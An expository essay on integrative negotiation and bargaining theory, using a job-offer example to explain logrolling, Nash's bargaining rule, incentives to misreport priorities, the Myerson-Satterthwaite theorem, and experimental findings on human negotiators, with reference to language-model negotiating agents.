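# How AI Negotiating Agents Can Find Agreements Better Than the Parties' Stated Demands

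## Positions, interests and joint gains

In a negotiation, parties who need each other's consent, such as an employer and a job candidate, work out terms they will all accept. Most negotiators open with demands and then haggle, each giving up part of its demand until they meet in between. Scholars have argued for about a century that haggling often leaves both parties with less than they could have had. The reasons behind two demands can be easier to reconcile than the demands themselves, but haggling gives the parties no cause to mention those reasons.

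Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to write text, have begun to do some of this bargaining. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) lists procurement, contracting, sales and coordination inside organisations among the uses. A program that negotiates for someone is an agent, and the person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Whether agents can find the better agreement depends on some distinctions that long predate the software.

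### From demands to reasons

A position is what a party demands. An interest is the need or aim that leads the party to make that demand. The distinction goes back at least to the American management writer Mary Parker Follett. In *Constructive Conflict* (1925), she named three ways of dealing with a conflict. In domination, one side wins. In compromise, each side gives up something for the sake of peace. In integration, the parties find a solution in which both sides' desires have a place.

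Follett's example came from a small room in the Harvard library, where another reader wanted the window open and she wanted it shut. They opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. This gave the other reader more air and kept the north wind from blowing on Follett, which was all either of them wanted. Negotiation scholars now call this kind of solution bridging, a new option that meets both parties' interests but matches neither position.

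Follett also described a wage dispute in Massachusetts in which the lowest-paid women in an industry earned $8 or $9 a week and their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Nobody could take that figure seriously as a single raise, so the employers learned nothing from it about what the women thought they should have. She concluded that a negotiator has to find "the real demand as against the demand put forward", and warned that people sometimes conceal the real demand on purpose and sometimes do not know it themselves. Her remedy was for everyone to be open about what they wanted. That is a lot to ask, since a party that shows how badly it wants something gives the other side a reason to demand more in return.

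Richard Walton and Robert McKersie, who counted Follett among their predecessors, gave the field its current labels in *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965). They called bargaining integrative when the parties look for changes that help both, and distributive when they divide a fixed amount, so that more for one is less for the other.

Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981) brought the idea to the general public. Its method has four rules: separate the people from the problem, focus on interests rather than positions, invent options for mutual gain, and insist on objective criteria. The book's best-known case is the Sinai Peninsula. In 1978 Egypt and Israel held incompatible positions on who should occupy it. Because Egypt's interest was sovereignty and Israel's was security, the 1979 peace treaty could serve both.

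Positions and interests are harder to separate than the book suggests. Chris Provis pointed out in 1996 that a union or a party may have an interest in internal unity, and may take up a position because the position unites its members. The interest behind such a group's demand is then partly an interest in making the demand. Provis also distinguished what helps people from what they believe will help them, which matters for any agent that learns about its principal by asking.

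### The terms

An issue is one term that an agreement has to settle, such as price or delivery date. A complete contract, *x*, has a value for every issue. The utility u_i(x) is a number for how much party *i* values contract *x* as a whole.

Each party also has something to fall back on if the talks fail. *Getting to Yes* named this the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, and b_i is its value to party *i* on the same scale. A party has no reason to sign a contract worth less to it than b_i. The zone of possible agreement is the set of contracts for which u_i(x) ≥ b_i for every party. If this zone is empty, the parties do better to walk away.

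Moving from contract *x* to contract *y* is a joint gain if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Formally, u_i(y) ≥ u_i(x) for every party i, with strict inequality for at least one. A contract is Pareto-efficient if no other available contract offers a joint gain over it, and the set of all such contracts is the Pareto frontier. The frontier depends on which contracts the parties are considering. Adding a new option can move it outward, so that a previously efficient contract is no longer efficient.

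### One job offer, three agreements

A job candidate and an employer have two issues open, salary and remote work. The candidate demands a high salary and fully remote work; the employer demands a low salary and full attendance at the office. The candidate puts 30 of 100 points on salary and 70 on remote work. The employer puts 70 on salary and 30 on attendance. Points change in a straight line between the two demands, so if *s* is how far the salary lies toward the candidate's demand (from 0 to 1) and *r* the same for remote work,

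u_candidate = 30s + 70r

u_employer = 70(1 − s) + 30(1 − r)

| Agreement | Candidate | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Split both issues down the middle | 50 | 50 |
| Candidate's salary, full office attendance | 30 | 30 |
| Employer's salary, fully remote work | 70 | 70 |
| Office days that end early, employer's salary | 65 | 95 |
| Office days that end early, salary 30% of the way toward the candidate's demand | 74 | 74 |

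Logrolling means giving way on an issue one values less in return for an issue one values more. Here it gives each side 20 points more than splitting both issues, even though splitting feels fair. An agent that knows the weights can find this deal by dividing the candidate's weight on each issue by the employer's, which gives 70/30 for remote work and 30/70 for salary. It then lets the candidate have the issue with the higher ratio first. **Trading across listed issues** is the first of the three tasks that an agent may face.

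But the weights are private, and they can't be inferred from the positions. Both parties made a demand on both issues, and a candidate with the weights reversed could have made the same demands. The second row of the table shows what happens when the parties guess wrong and trade. Each gives way on the issue it cares about more, and both finish 20 points below the lazy split. If both had put 50 points on each issue, there would have been nothing to trade, because every possible contract would have given them a combined 100 points. The second task is therefore **learning private priorities**, or finding out how much each party values each issue. People often fail at this even when they could simply ask each other.

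At 70 points each, the parties have reached the frontier for salary and remote work. The candidate then explains that remote work matters so much because it leaves time to collect a child from school. Office days that end early would also allow this. They are worth 65 of the 70 points the candidate assigns to remote work, and the employer, which gets its staff into the building for most of the day, keeps 25 of its 30. This change alone would leave the candidate 5 points below the logrolled deal, so the employer has to offer a higher salary. Moving the salary 30% of the way toward the candidate's demand gives the candidate 9 points and takes 21 from the employer, leaving each with 74. No mixture of salary and remote work could have done this, because a candidate who gets 74 points from those two issues leaves the employer fewer than 61.

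**Finding unlisted options**, the third task, requires adding to the known set of contracts that the first two tasks work within. Neither party's formula assigned any value to office days that end early until someone thought of them. Even an exact estimate of the candidate's weights (30 and 70) would not have revealed the school run, which was the need behind the 70 points on remote work.

The extra points can also decide whether the parties reach a deal. If each party has a BATNA worth 72 points, no contract covering only salary and remote work gives both of them that much, so the zone of possible agreement is empty and they reach no deal. When they can also negotiate office days that end early, they find a contract that gives both at least 72 points, and they sign.

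### Why the points do not add up across people

A party's utility scale shows which contracts it prefers and how much it must gain on one issue to make up for a loss on another. The total of 100 is a convention, and multiplying all the employer's numbers by ten would not change any of its choices. Scores of 74 each therefore don't show that the parties got equal shares.

That multiplication changes which deal has the highest combined points, even though neither party wants anything different. With only the two listed issues, the logrolled deal has the highest total on the original scales, at 140. On the new scales, the highest total is 1,000, which the parties reach by giving the employer everything. A rule that tells the parties to maximise their combined points therefore depends on how each party's scale is set.

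The Pareto test avoids this problem by comparing each party only with itself. The candidate does better with 74 points than with 70, and the employer does better with 740 than with 700, whatever units each uses. Nobody has to decide how a parent's free afternoon measures up against a company's payroll. But the test often can't rank two contracts. A contract that gives the candidate 100 points and the employer 0 is also Pareto-efficient, since any change that helps the employer hurts the candidate.

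### Who gets the gain

The main criticism of *Getting to Yes* starts from that gap. James J. White, a law professor at the University of Michigan, complained in a 1984 review that the book neglects the part of negotiation in which one party's gain is the other's loss. In the job offer, for example, if office days end early, any salary from about 17% to 36% of the way toward the candidate's demand leaves both parties at least as well off as the logrolled deal did. The employer gets the whole improvement at the bottom of that range, and the candidate gets it at the top. Knowing about the school run doesn't determine where in the range the salary should fall.

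Fisher replied that he had written a book of advice, and that parties can treat the division as a shared problem. The book's fourth rule is to do this using objective criteria, which for a salary might mean the going rate for the job. This helps when there is one going rate, but Gerald Steinberg had already objected in 1982 that parties often cannot agree on which criterion is objective. If a candidate and an employer each bring a favourable salary survey, they still have to haggle.

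Indisputably's *Against Integrative Bargaining*, a post on a law teachers' blog, recounts a talk in which the legal scholar Russell Korobkin went further and argued that few truly integrative deals exist. He also said that integrative bargaining changes a negotiation only when it moves a party's reservation point, the worst terms that party would accept. The second claim holds in the example, but it is less damaging than it sounds. If the employer has a BATNA of 40 points, it would go at most 43% of the way toward the candidate's salary demand with fully remote work, and 79% with office days that end early. That is a large change, though it leaves a wider range to fight over.

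An invented example cannot show how many real negotiations contain an option like this. Indisputably's *The Over-Emphasis on Integrative Negotiation Pedagogy* suggests that teachers may have given integrative problems more attention than their frequency warrants because they are more fun to teach.

### How a language model agent negotiates

An agent starts from instructions that the other side cannot see. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) outlines one such set. The instructions give the agent's role, its hard limits and a formula for utility, and they ban deals with negative utility. They prescribe a routine before every decision (identify, recall, calculate, decide). They also give tactical advice, such as naming precise figures, making smaller and smaller concessions to signal a limit, and exploring bonuses and bundles besides money. The agent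 reasons in text that only it can see, then acts through software commands, including one that sends a message and one that makes an offer.

Cosentino and colleagues measured this by having two agents bargain over ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery time, trade-in value, warranty and colour. Each agent's utility was a private weighted sum, like the candidate's but with more parts. At every turn, the agent produced a reasoning trace and a proposed deal in a fixed template that a computer could score. In some runs, the researchers also gave one or both agents a ranked summary of the other's priorities, so those agents had much less to learn about those priorities but still had to work out the trades.

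Two of their choices affect what the scores can mean. They set each agent's walk-away value at its worst feasible contract, so almost any deal beats leaving, and the experiment provides little evidence about when an agent should refuse. They also report the sum of the two utilities, after rescaling each so that 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal outcome. This rescaling is sensible, but the sum still adds one party's points to another's. Another reported measure, the distance to the nearest Pareto-efficient contract, avoids this problem because a distance of zero means the same thing in any units. However, efficiency here is defined only over the ten listed terms, so any term the agents add doesn't count toward the score.

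Messages may matter less than one would expect when the contract consists of numbers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply chain bargaining, repeated its main experiment with messages switched off, so agents could only make, accept or reject numerical offers. Models from different providers still divided the gains in their characteristic ways. Numerical offers can reveal a good deal about how much a party cares about each listed issue, but a candidate who can send only a salary and a number of remote days has no way to mention the school run.

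## What bargaining theory says about revealing interests

A candidate who is free to mention the school run may still have good reason not to. Whether disclosing an interest helps depends on what the other side does with it, a problem economists have studied since 1950. They first assumed that the parties know each other's preferences, then studied what changes when each party can keep its preferences private.

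### Bargaining with nothing hidden

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two highly rational bargainers of equal skill, each with "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". He listed conditions that their agreement should meet. No other available contract should be better for both. If the two parties' situations mirror each other, they should gain equally. Striking out contracts that they would not have chosen anyway should not change their choice, and neither should a change in the units of either party's utility. Nash proved that only one rule meets all these conditions. The parties choose the contract *x* that maximises the product of their gains over their BATNAs,

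(u_1(x) − b_1) × (u_2(x) − b_2),

among the contracts that leave neither of them below its BATNA.

In the job offer, suppose walking away is worth 0 points to each side. Splitting both issues evenly gives a product of 50 × 50 = 2,500. The logrolled deal, with fully remote work at the employer's salary, gives 70 × 70 = 4,900, more than any other combination of salary and remote work. Multiplying the employer's points by ten multiplies every product by ten, so it doesn't change the ranking under Nash's rule, though it can under a rule that adds up points.

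Nash's example is a case of logrolling, though he didn't call it that. Bill and Jack barter small possessions, and Nash's rule has Bill trade a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. The pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so most of the gain comes from moving it. The whip and the bat are worth the same to both boys, so moving them adds no total value but compensates Jack.

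BATNAs affect the result too. If the employer has another applicant worth 50 points to it, the product is largest when remote work is set five-sixths of the way toward the candidate's demand and the salary is the one the employer wants. The employer gets 75 points and the candidate 58.3. The employer would get the same 75 points if it had no other applicant but convinced the candidate that it did.

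Under Nash's rule, the candidate can also end up worse off for mentioning the school run. Once office days that end early are an option, the largest product is 65 × 95 = 6,175, at the employer's salary. The employer rises from 70 points to 95 and the candidate drops from 70 to 65. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Under that rule each gets 74 points, so both gain from the disclosure. Both rules rest on conditions that look reasonable, and a candidate who doesn't know which rule better describes the coming negotiation can't tell whether mentioning the school run will help.

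### Lying about priorities

Now suppose the weights aren't known in advance, so a program asks each side for its weights, applies Nash's rule to the answers and announces the contract. The employer truthfully reports 70 on salary and 30 on attendance. The candidate's real weights are 30 on salary and 70 on attendance, but the candidate reports the same weights as the employer.

The two sides now report the same weights, so every efficient contract gives them 100 reported points in total, which the program splits equally. One such contract gives the candidate all the remote work and 2/7 of the salary range, since 30 + 70 × 2/7 = 50. By the candidate's true weights, that contract is worth 70 + 30 × 2/7, or 78.6 points, while the employer gets 50. The candidate appears to have given up most of the issue it cares about, but the salary it gave up is worth only 21.4 points to it.

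The employer can do the same by claiming the candidate's weights. If both sides misreport this way, the program will treat money as the candidate's main interest and office attendance as the employer's, and give each side the issue it values less. Each then gets 30 points by its true weights, less than the 50 it would get from splitting every issue evenly without answering any questions.

| True points (candidate, employer) | Employer honest | Employer claims the candidate's weights |
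|---|---|---|
| Candidate honest | 70, 70 | 50, 78.6 |
| Candidate claims the employer's weights | 78.6, 50 | 30, 30 |

A party does better by lying if it expects the other side to be honest, but if it expects a lie, it does better by being honest, which earns it 50 points instead of 30. If these are the only choices and neither side can predict the other, in equilibrium each lies 30% of the time. Each then averages 64 points, 6 fewer than if both always told the truth, and in 9% of negotiations both lie and make the backwards trade.

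When only one side lies, the contract is still Pareto-efficient, meaning no other mix of salary and remote work would make either side better off without hurting the other. But the lie has moved points from the employer to the candidate. A test that measures only distance to the Pareto frontier, one of the measures Cosentino and colleagues reported, would still give this deal a perfect score.

However, the lie has to be precise. If the candidate claims 70 points on salary, several contracts tie at 50 reported points for each side, and some of them are bad for the candidate. Claiming 69 removes the tie, and Nash's rule then gives the candidate all the remote work and 27.5% of the salary range, which is truly worth 78.3 points to the candidate. Claiming 71 makes the candidate appear to value salary more than the employer does, so the program awards the candidate 5/7 of the salary range and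 no remote work, which is truly worth only 21.4 points.

So a candidate needs to know the employer's weights to lie well. Suppose the candidate knows only that the employer is equally likely to have weights of 70/30 or 30/70, and that the employer will answer truthfully. An honest candidate gets 70 points against the first kind of employer and 50 against the second, an average of 60. A candidate who claims to care mostly about salary gets at best 78.6 and 30, an average of 54.3. No other claim about the weights beats honesty under this rule either. Learning the other side's private priorities therefore helps an agent both propose the right trade and choose the right lie.

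### The deals that no procedure can save

Besides priorities, most negotiations involve the worst price each side would accept. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when each side keeps this price private, some loss of potential gains from trade is unavoidable.

A seller owns an object worth *c* to it, and a buyer values the object at *v*. Each knows its own value and treats the other's as an independent random draw. Each value can fall anywhere in its range, and the two ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance whether *v* is greater than *c*. Both parties are risk-neutral, so they care only about their average gain. Either can refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and no outsider adds money. The theorem is that no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object is sold exactly when *v* is greater than *c*.

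"No procedure" includes any conversation that two language models might have. The proof can cover so much because it uses the revelation principle. Suppose the parties to any bargaining game have equilibrium strategies, and a coordinator asks each party for its number in confidence, works out what that party would have done in the game, and carries out the result. Neither party has a reason to lie to this coordinator. If lying helped a party, it could have done better in the original game by acting as if its number were different, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Every equilibrium of every bargaining game therefore has the same outcome as one in which both parties tell a coordinator the truth, so Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to examine the truthful ones.

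Myerson and Satterthwaite found that it costs too much to get both parties to tell the truth. A coordinator can make them honest by charging the buyer the seller's reported minimum price, *c*, and paying the seller the buyer's reported maximum price, *v*, because then neither party's report affects its own price. But the coordinator loses *v* − *c* on every sale, which is the whole gain from the trade. If *v* and *c* are each equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, the expected loss is 1/6, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other set of payments could achieve the same result with a smaller subsidy.

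The theorem's result depends on its conditions. If the seller's cost can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every sale that should happen. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can also trade efficiently despite private information if they are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth affects their valuations enough. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* also lists earlier work in which the loss shrinks as the number of buyers and sellers grows. The original theorem covers only one object. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) study what they call a minimal departure from it, with two parties and two assets, and each party's private information already has three dimensions.

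### How much is lost

In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple procedure in which the buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise they don't trade.

With *v* and *c* uniform between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which

buyer's bid = 2v/3 + 1/12

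seller's ask = 2c/3 + 1/4.

If the seller follows its own formula, its asks spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. A buyer who raises its bid *b* slightly wins some extra trades, each worth *v* − *b* to it. It also pays more for every trade it would have won anyway, by half the amount of the raise, which costs it ½(*b* − 1/4). The buyer's best bid is where the gain equals the loss, which gives its formula, *b* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12. The seller's formula follows in the same way.

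The buyer and seller trade only when the bid is at least as high as the ask, which happens only when *v* − *c* is at least 1/4. For example, if one unit is $10,000, a seller who would accept $4,000 for a used car asks $5,167, and a buyer who would pay up to $6,000 bids $4,833. They don't trade, even though the car is worth $2,000 more to the buyer than to the seller.

If *d* is the gap between *v* and *c*, the average gain from all worthwhile sales is the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Counting only sales where *d* is at least 1/4 leaves 9/64, so the parties realise 27/32, or 84.4%, of the possible gains. They miss about 44% of the worthwhile sales, but these are the ones with the smallest gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure can beat this average for these uniform values.

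The car's owner and the buyer would probably keep negotiating. Each sealed price corresponds to exactly one value, so once the prices are open both can work out that they are missing a joint gain of $2,000. If they expect to reopen the talks, though, they have reason to submit different prices at the start. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* models a negotiation that has no final round because neither party can commit to walking away. The parties have to reveal something about their values before they can agree, and they often trade only after a delay that makes the deal worth less to them. Software can exchange offers in seconds, but this may not remove the delay. If a party waits to show that it is in no hurry, the wait has to be long enough that a party in a hurry would not accept it.

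### Linking many decisions

A party that can claim to be desperate every time will do so, but the rules could limit how often it may make that claim. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) builds a general procedure on this idea. In its smallest example, two people vote on two separate questions. If each question is decided on its own, both voters claim to feel strongly about it. If each voter may claim strong feelings on only one of the two, they do best by honestly picking the one they care about more.

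In one bargaining example, a seller's cost is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and a buyer's value is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The same pair negotiates many such sales at once. The seller must report each possible cost on exactly a fifth of the sales, and the buyer must do the same with each possible value. Every sale in which the reported value exceeds the reported cost then goes ahead, at a price halfway between the two. A seller who would like to report a cost of 0.9 on every sale can do so on only a fifth of them, and does best to choose the sales where its cost really is 0.9.

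This works because the seller doesn't know which sales the buyer will report a high value for. If it did, it could make its false claims on those sales, much as the candidate who knows the employer's weights lies despite having a fixed budget of 100 points.

Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that as the number of linked decisions grows, the loss from private information shrinks toward zero, whether or not the parties exchange money. A party that is as truthful as its quota allows is assured of getting close to its target, whatever the others do. The quota will sometimes force it to lie, since a seller's real costs rarely fall into exact fifths. The share of forced lies is at most of the order of 1/√K for *K* decisions, so halving that bound takes four times as many decisions. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a more refined procedure for bargaining, in which the loss falls exponentially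 as *K* grows.

The original proof contained a small error. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, point out that a party may prefer to lie more often than its quota requires. For example, a diner must order each of three dishes once over three evenings but wants A, A and B. Ordering A, C, B involves one lie. But if the diner can't bear C on an evening when they want A, they will prefer A, B, C, which involves two. The theorem still holds with a looser limit on the number of lies, because the share of lies goes to zero even so.

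Its conditions are harder to meet. The decisions must be numerous, similar and independent, and their combined value must be the sum of their separate values. Everyone must also know how often each value tends to occur, so that the quotas are right. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) studies a related setting, in which one party lets a better-informed party decide within limits. It shows that the first party gains nothing by linking the decisions if it knows nothing about how their circumstances are jointly distributed. Some parties may also do better by withdrawing. For example, a seller whose cost is at least 0.7 on all 500 of its sales would lose by sticking to the quotas. Jackson and Sonnenschein let such a seller cancel only the entire package, because a party that could cancel single sales could lie selectively and then back out of the ones that went wrong.

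A person choosing a job is far from meeting these conditions, but an agent that buys thousands of similar parts from the same supplier comes much closer.

### Telling a mediator, or waiting until the deal is signed

Follett wanted the parties to be open with each other, but being open with a mediator who keeps secrets is less risky. In the job offer, a confidential program can find the 70-point trade without showing either side the other's answers. Honesty is then the candidate's best policy, as long as the candidate cannot guess the employer's weights. If everyone knows that employers in that industry care about payroll above all, the candidate can guess them despite the confidentiality.

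A mediator can't recover the missing car sales, however. The coordinator in Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof already hears both parties in confidence, so the 84.4% ceiling applies to mediated sales as well. A broker who subsidised sales could exceed it, but one who wants to profit from them reduces the gains further. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, with the same uniform values, the most profitable broker would allow a sale only when the gap is at least 1/2. This realises half of the possible gains, and the broker keeps half of the amount realised. The operator of a for-profit AI mediator could have the same incentive to restrict sales.

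Howard Raiffa, a professor of managerial economics at Harvard, suggested in *Post-settlement settlements* (1985) that parties be candid after they have reached an agreement. They would then try to improve it, and either side could insist on keeping the original. In *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, Weiss describes the parties pausing before they carry out the agreement to ask each other whether it could be better.

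This solves the candidate's problem with the school run. If the parties first sign the logrolled deal, each is guaranteed 70 points, and these become the new BATNAs. Nash's rule then sets the salary 26% of the way toward the candidate's demand, with office days that end early. The candidate gets 72.9 points and the employer 76.7. The candidate therefore gains almost 3 points by disclosing the school run after signing, but would have lost 5 by disclosing it before.

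The protection is incomplete. Each side still has a reason to understate how much the change is worth to it, in order to get a larger share of the improvement. Parties who expect a second round may also fight harder over the first contract, because it sets their fallback. A second round also requires a first contract to improve, which the car's owner and would-be buyer don't have. A pair that lied and got 30 points each does have one, and could more than double its points by swapping the terms, but each side would have to ask for the opposite of what it had said it wanted.

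### Which limits a better agent could escape

The bargainers in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model calculate perfectly and never tire or take offence, but when their values are uniformly distributed, they still lose about a sixth of the possible gains. Greater intelligence therefore can't get an agent past this limit. It might even hurt when the issue is priorities, since an agent that understands its counterpart well is also better able to lie to it.

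The theorem concerns parties who follow their own interest, so two parties who report their true values even when they would gain by lying can complete every worthwhile sale. Building agents that never lie would not guarantee this, because an agent can only pass on what it believes, and a candidate who gains by claiming 69/31 can make that claim to its own agent. The incentive to lie then moves to the conversation between the principal and its agent. To remove it, the agent would need to learn its principal's values from something the principal can't easily slant, such as a record of past choices, and the principal would have to be willing to use such an agent. How often agents misstate interests in practice is a separate, empirical question.

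Incentives don't explain the losses from splitting every issue evenly or from honestly misjudging the other side's priorities. Nash assumed that each bargainer "can accurately compare his desires for various things", which is hard for a person facing a ten-term contract. Raiffa's second round requires someone to reopen a deal that everyone is relieved to have finished, and linking requires both sides to keep count of their claims over hundreds of decisions. An agent might do all this easily, but its comparisons can be no better than its information about its principal.

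The theorems don't limit what new options negotiators can invent, because each starts from a fixed set of possible outcomes. Nash's rule can rank an option such as office days that end early once it is in the set, but it gives no method for coming up with such options.

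## What experiments show about human negotiators

Two honest people who would both profit from a trade often fail to make it. Psychologists have studied these failures for decades by giving pairs of people an invented negotiation and scoring the deals they reach. The car sale that Cosentino and colleagues gave their agents has the same design. Agents can copy several techniques that raised people's scores.

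### Two people and two payoff tables

In the standard experiment, two people play roles such as job candidate and recruiter. Each receives a private payoff table listing the points they earn for each possible outcome on every issue. The pair negotiates for a fixed time, and the researcher adds up the points.

Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008), in *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, used a job negotiation with eight issues. Two were opposed, such as salary, where the recruiter lost a point for every point the candidate gained. Two were compatible, because both parties wanted the same thing, such as a posting in San Francisco. The other four were tradeable, because each mattered more to one party than to the other. The bonus was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate and 1,600 to the recruiter, and vacation time was worth up to 1,600 to the candidate and 4,000 to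 the recruiter. If points rise in even steps, settling both issues at the midpoint gives each party 2,800 points. If the candidate gets its preferred bonus and the recruiter gets its preferred vacation terms, each party gets 4,000.

Researchers usually report the pair's combined points, which could reach 13,200 in this exercise. That total is only a rough guide to efficiency. The pair gets 5,600 points from the bonus and vacation whether the candidate wins both or the two sides split them evenly, but only the even split could be changed to give both sides more.

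### The belief that interests are opposed

Payoff tables also let researchers measure what negotiators believe, by asking each party to guess the other's table and comparing the guess with the real one. In two studies reported in *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) found that most people begin by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own, which negotiation scholars call the fixed-pie belief. People who judged the other side's interests accurately did better, and those who learned about them early earned more than those who learned late. Most of the learning took place in the first few minutes. In a companion chapter, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, they stress how early a negotiator drops the mistaken belief.

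Belief in a fixed pie can produce two errors, which Thompson and Hastie found to be unrelated. A recruiter may assume that the candidate has the same priorities, and so see nothing to trade. Or the recruiter may assume that the candidate wants to avoid San Francisco, and start bargaining over a location they both want. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) describes an eight-issue simulation by Thompson in which 39% of pairs missed the outcome they both preferred on at least one of two compatible issues. Even negotiators who reached that outcome often thought they had beaten the other side.

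A lose–lose agreement is one that is worse for both parties than another readily available option. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and found that such agreements were pervasive. Some people made them even though they realised their interests were compatible, so correcting a negotiator's beliefs won't always prevent them.

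Estimates of how common the fixed-pie belief is depend on what researchers ask. When asked to estimate the other side's score after a role-play, most people guess that it is about the same as their own. They may still believe that the pie was fixed and that they split it evenly.

People can also distrust a good proposal because of who makes it. Bazerman recounts a 1990 study in which Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked people to judge an arms reduction plan. When the interviewer attributed the plan to the Soviet leader Gorbachev, 56% thought it greatly favoured the Soviet Union, while 27% thought it favoured the Soviet Union when the interviewer implied that it came from President Reagan. An agent that finds a real joint gain may therefore have trouble convincing the other side that it is one.

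### Exchanging priorities

Negotiators could reach better agreements by telling each other what matters to them. *Information exchange in negotiation* (Thompson, 1991) tested this in two experiments. In one, both members of a pair had information about each other's interests or both sought it. In the other, Thompson told only one member of each pair to provide or seek information and gave the partner no instructions about communication. Either providing or seeking information made people's judgments more accurate and their agreements better, even when only one party did it. An AI agent may therefore be able to improve a deal even if its counterpart doesn't use the same method.

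Negotiators can learn each other's private priorities by exchanging them, but the party that tells takes most of the risk. In the earlier job offer, an honest candidate ended up with 50 points instead of 70 when the employer lied about its weights. Asking is less risky, though Bazerman notes that negotiators tend to return each other's behaviour, so a party that asks may have to answer too. *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021) reports that Dean Pruitt and Steven Lewis concluded in 1975 that people probably need some trust before they will exchange such information. They also thought that a typical bargainer needs at least a minimum of this information to work out a deal that serves both sides.

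Negotiators' motives affect how useful it is to share information. *Motives and Cognitions in Negotiation* (O'Connor, 1997) studied videotaped negotiations among 176 undergraduates. Pairs with a cooperative motive shared information, and the more they shared, the better they understood each other. Pairs who cared only about their own results shared little, and what they did share was unrelated to how well they understood each other. Information exchange tended to settle the tradeable issues, but first offers largely decided the compatible ones. This may be because a job candidate who opens by asking for San Francisco, which the employer also wants, simply gets it, while one who opens with a compromise city may get the compromise. If so, negotiators do better to open with their true preference on a compatible issue, though some pretend to disagree so they can get something in return for conceding.

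Negotiators who know more about each other don't always reach more agreements. Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, had people bargain over several issues and varied how much they knew about each other's valuations and costs. Extra information helped pairs agree when there was little to gain. When there was a lot to gain, they took more risks and disagreed about what was fair, which cancelled the benefit of the information.

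### Learning from packages

Pruitt and Lewis also saw negotiators look for trades by trial and error. These people proposed several packages that were worth the same to them, watched the reactions, and moved to a lower target only when nothing at the current one was acceptable. In the job offer, a candidate who starts with a target of 80 points and then drops to 70 could propose these packages:

| Candidate's package | Candidate | Employer |
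|---|---|---|
| Fully remote, salary a third of the way toward the candidate's demand | 80 | 47 |
| Candidate's salary, remote work five-sevenths of the way | 80 | 9 |
| Fully remote, employer's salary | 70 | 70 |
| Candidate's salary, remote work four-sevenths of the way | 70 | 13 |

An employer that insists on at least 60 points accepts the third package, so the candidate has found the best trade on the listed issues without knowing the employer's weights. Pruitt later observed pairs who reached high combined scores this way without understanding each other's priorities.

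Negotiating issues as a package lets the parties trade one listed issue for another, and a party that pays attention to what the other side gives up can also learn its priorities. Settling one issue at a time prevents both. Once a job candidate and an employer have agreed on a salary, for example, the candidate can no longer accept a lower one in return for remote work. Bochet and colleagues found that being able to make offers on combinations of issues was critical for reaching agreement.

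Earlier evidence on packages that people choose to make themselves was mixed. Yao and colleagues cite studies that found a negative link with combined points, a positive link and no link. Their own meta-analysis, which pools results from many studies, found that frequent package offers predicted higher combined points, even after accounting for how much information the parties shared. In a second study, of senior managers, people with little trust in the other side used packages more often than trusting people did. Those who considered how the issues fitted together learned more from the packages and reached better deals. So a party discloses less by offering a package than by frankly stating its priorities, but the other side has to work harder to interpret the package.

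A party can also offer several equally valued packages at once and ask the other side to choose. In six experiments, Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues (2019) compared this with opening with a single package, in *Multiple Equivalent Simultaneous Offers (MESOs) Reduce the Negotiator Dilemma*. The party making the offers did better, because recipients saw a choice as a more sincere attempt to reach agreement. The researchers also report higher combined outcomes, which they attribute to the greater chance that one of several packages suits the recipient as a starting point. But Yao and colleagues describe these effects on combined outcomes as "largely mixed across studies", and *The Negotiator's Dilemma*, an article from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, notes that recipients gained slightly less than they did from a single offer. The evidence that simultaneous offers benefit the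 party making them is therefore stronger than the evidence that they raise combined outcomes.

They can serve the tasks of trading and learning priorities together, but people find them hard to construct and to read. In the Program on Negotiation's example, a manager offers a job candidate three packages:

- $100,000, one remote day a week and a three-year contract
- $95,000, one remote day and a two-year contract
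- $90,000, two remote days and a one-year contract

The candidate prefers the $95,000 package but wants more salary. He passed up an extra $5,000 in salary to make the contract a year shorter, so its length matters to him, although the article concludes that he is flexible about it. The manager supposedly values all three of her packages equally and cares most about limiting remote work. These claims conflict if each year of contract length is worth $5,000 of salary to her, because the second remote day would then make no difference to her.

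Medvec and Galinsky say in *Putting more on the table* that a party needs a scoring system for its own issues before it can make such offers. Software can do the arithmetic easily, but it still has to get the scores from its principal.

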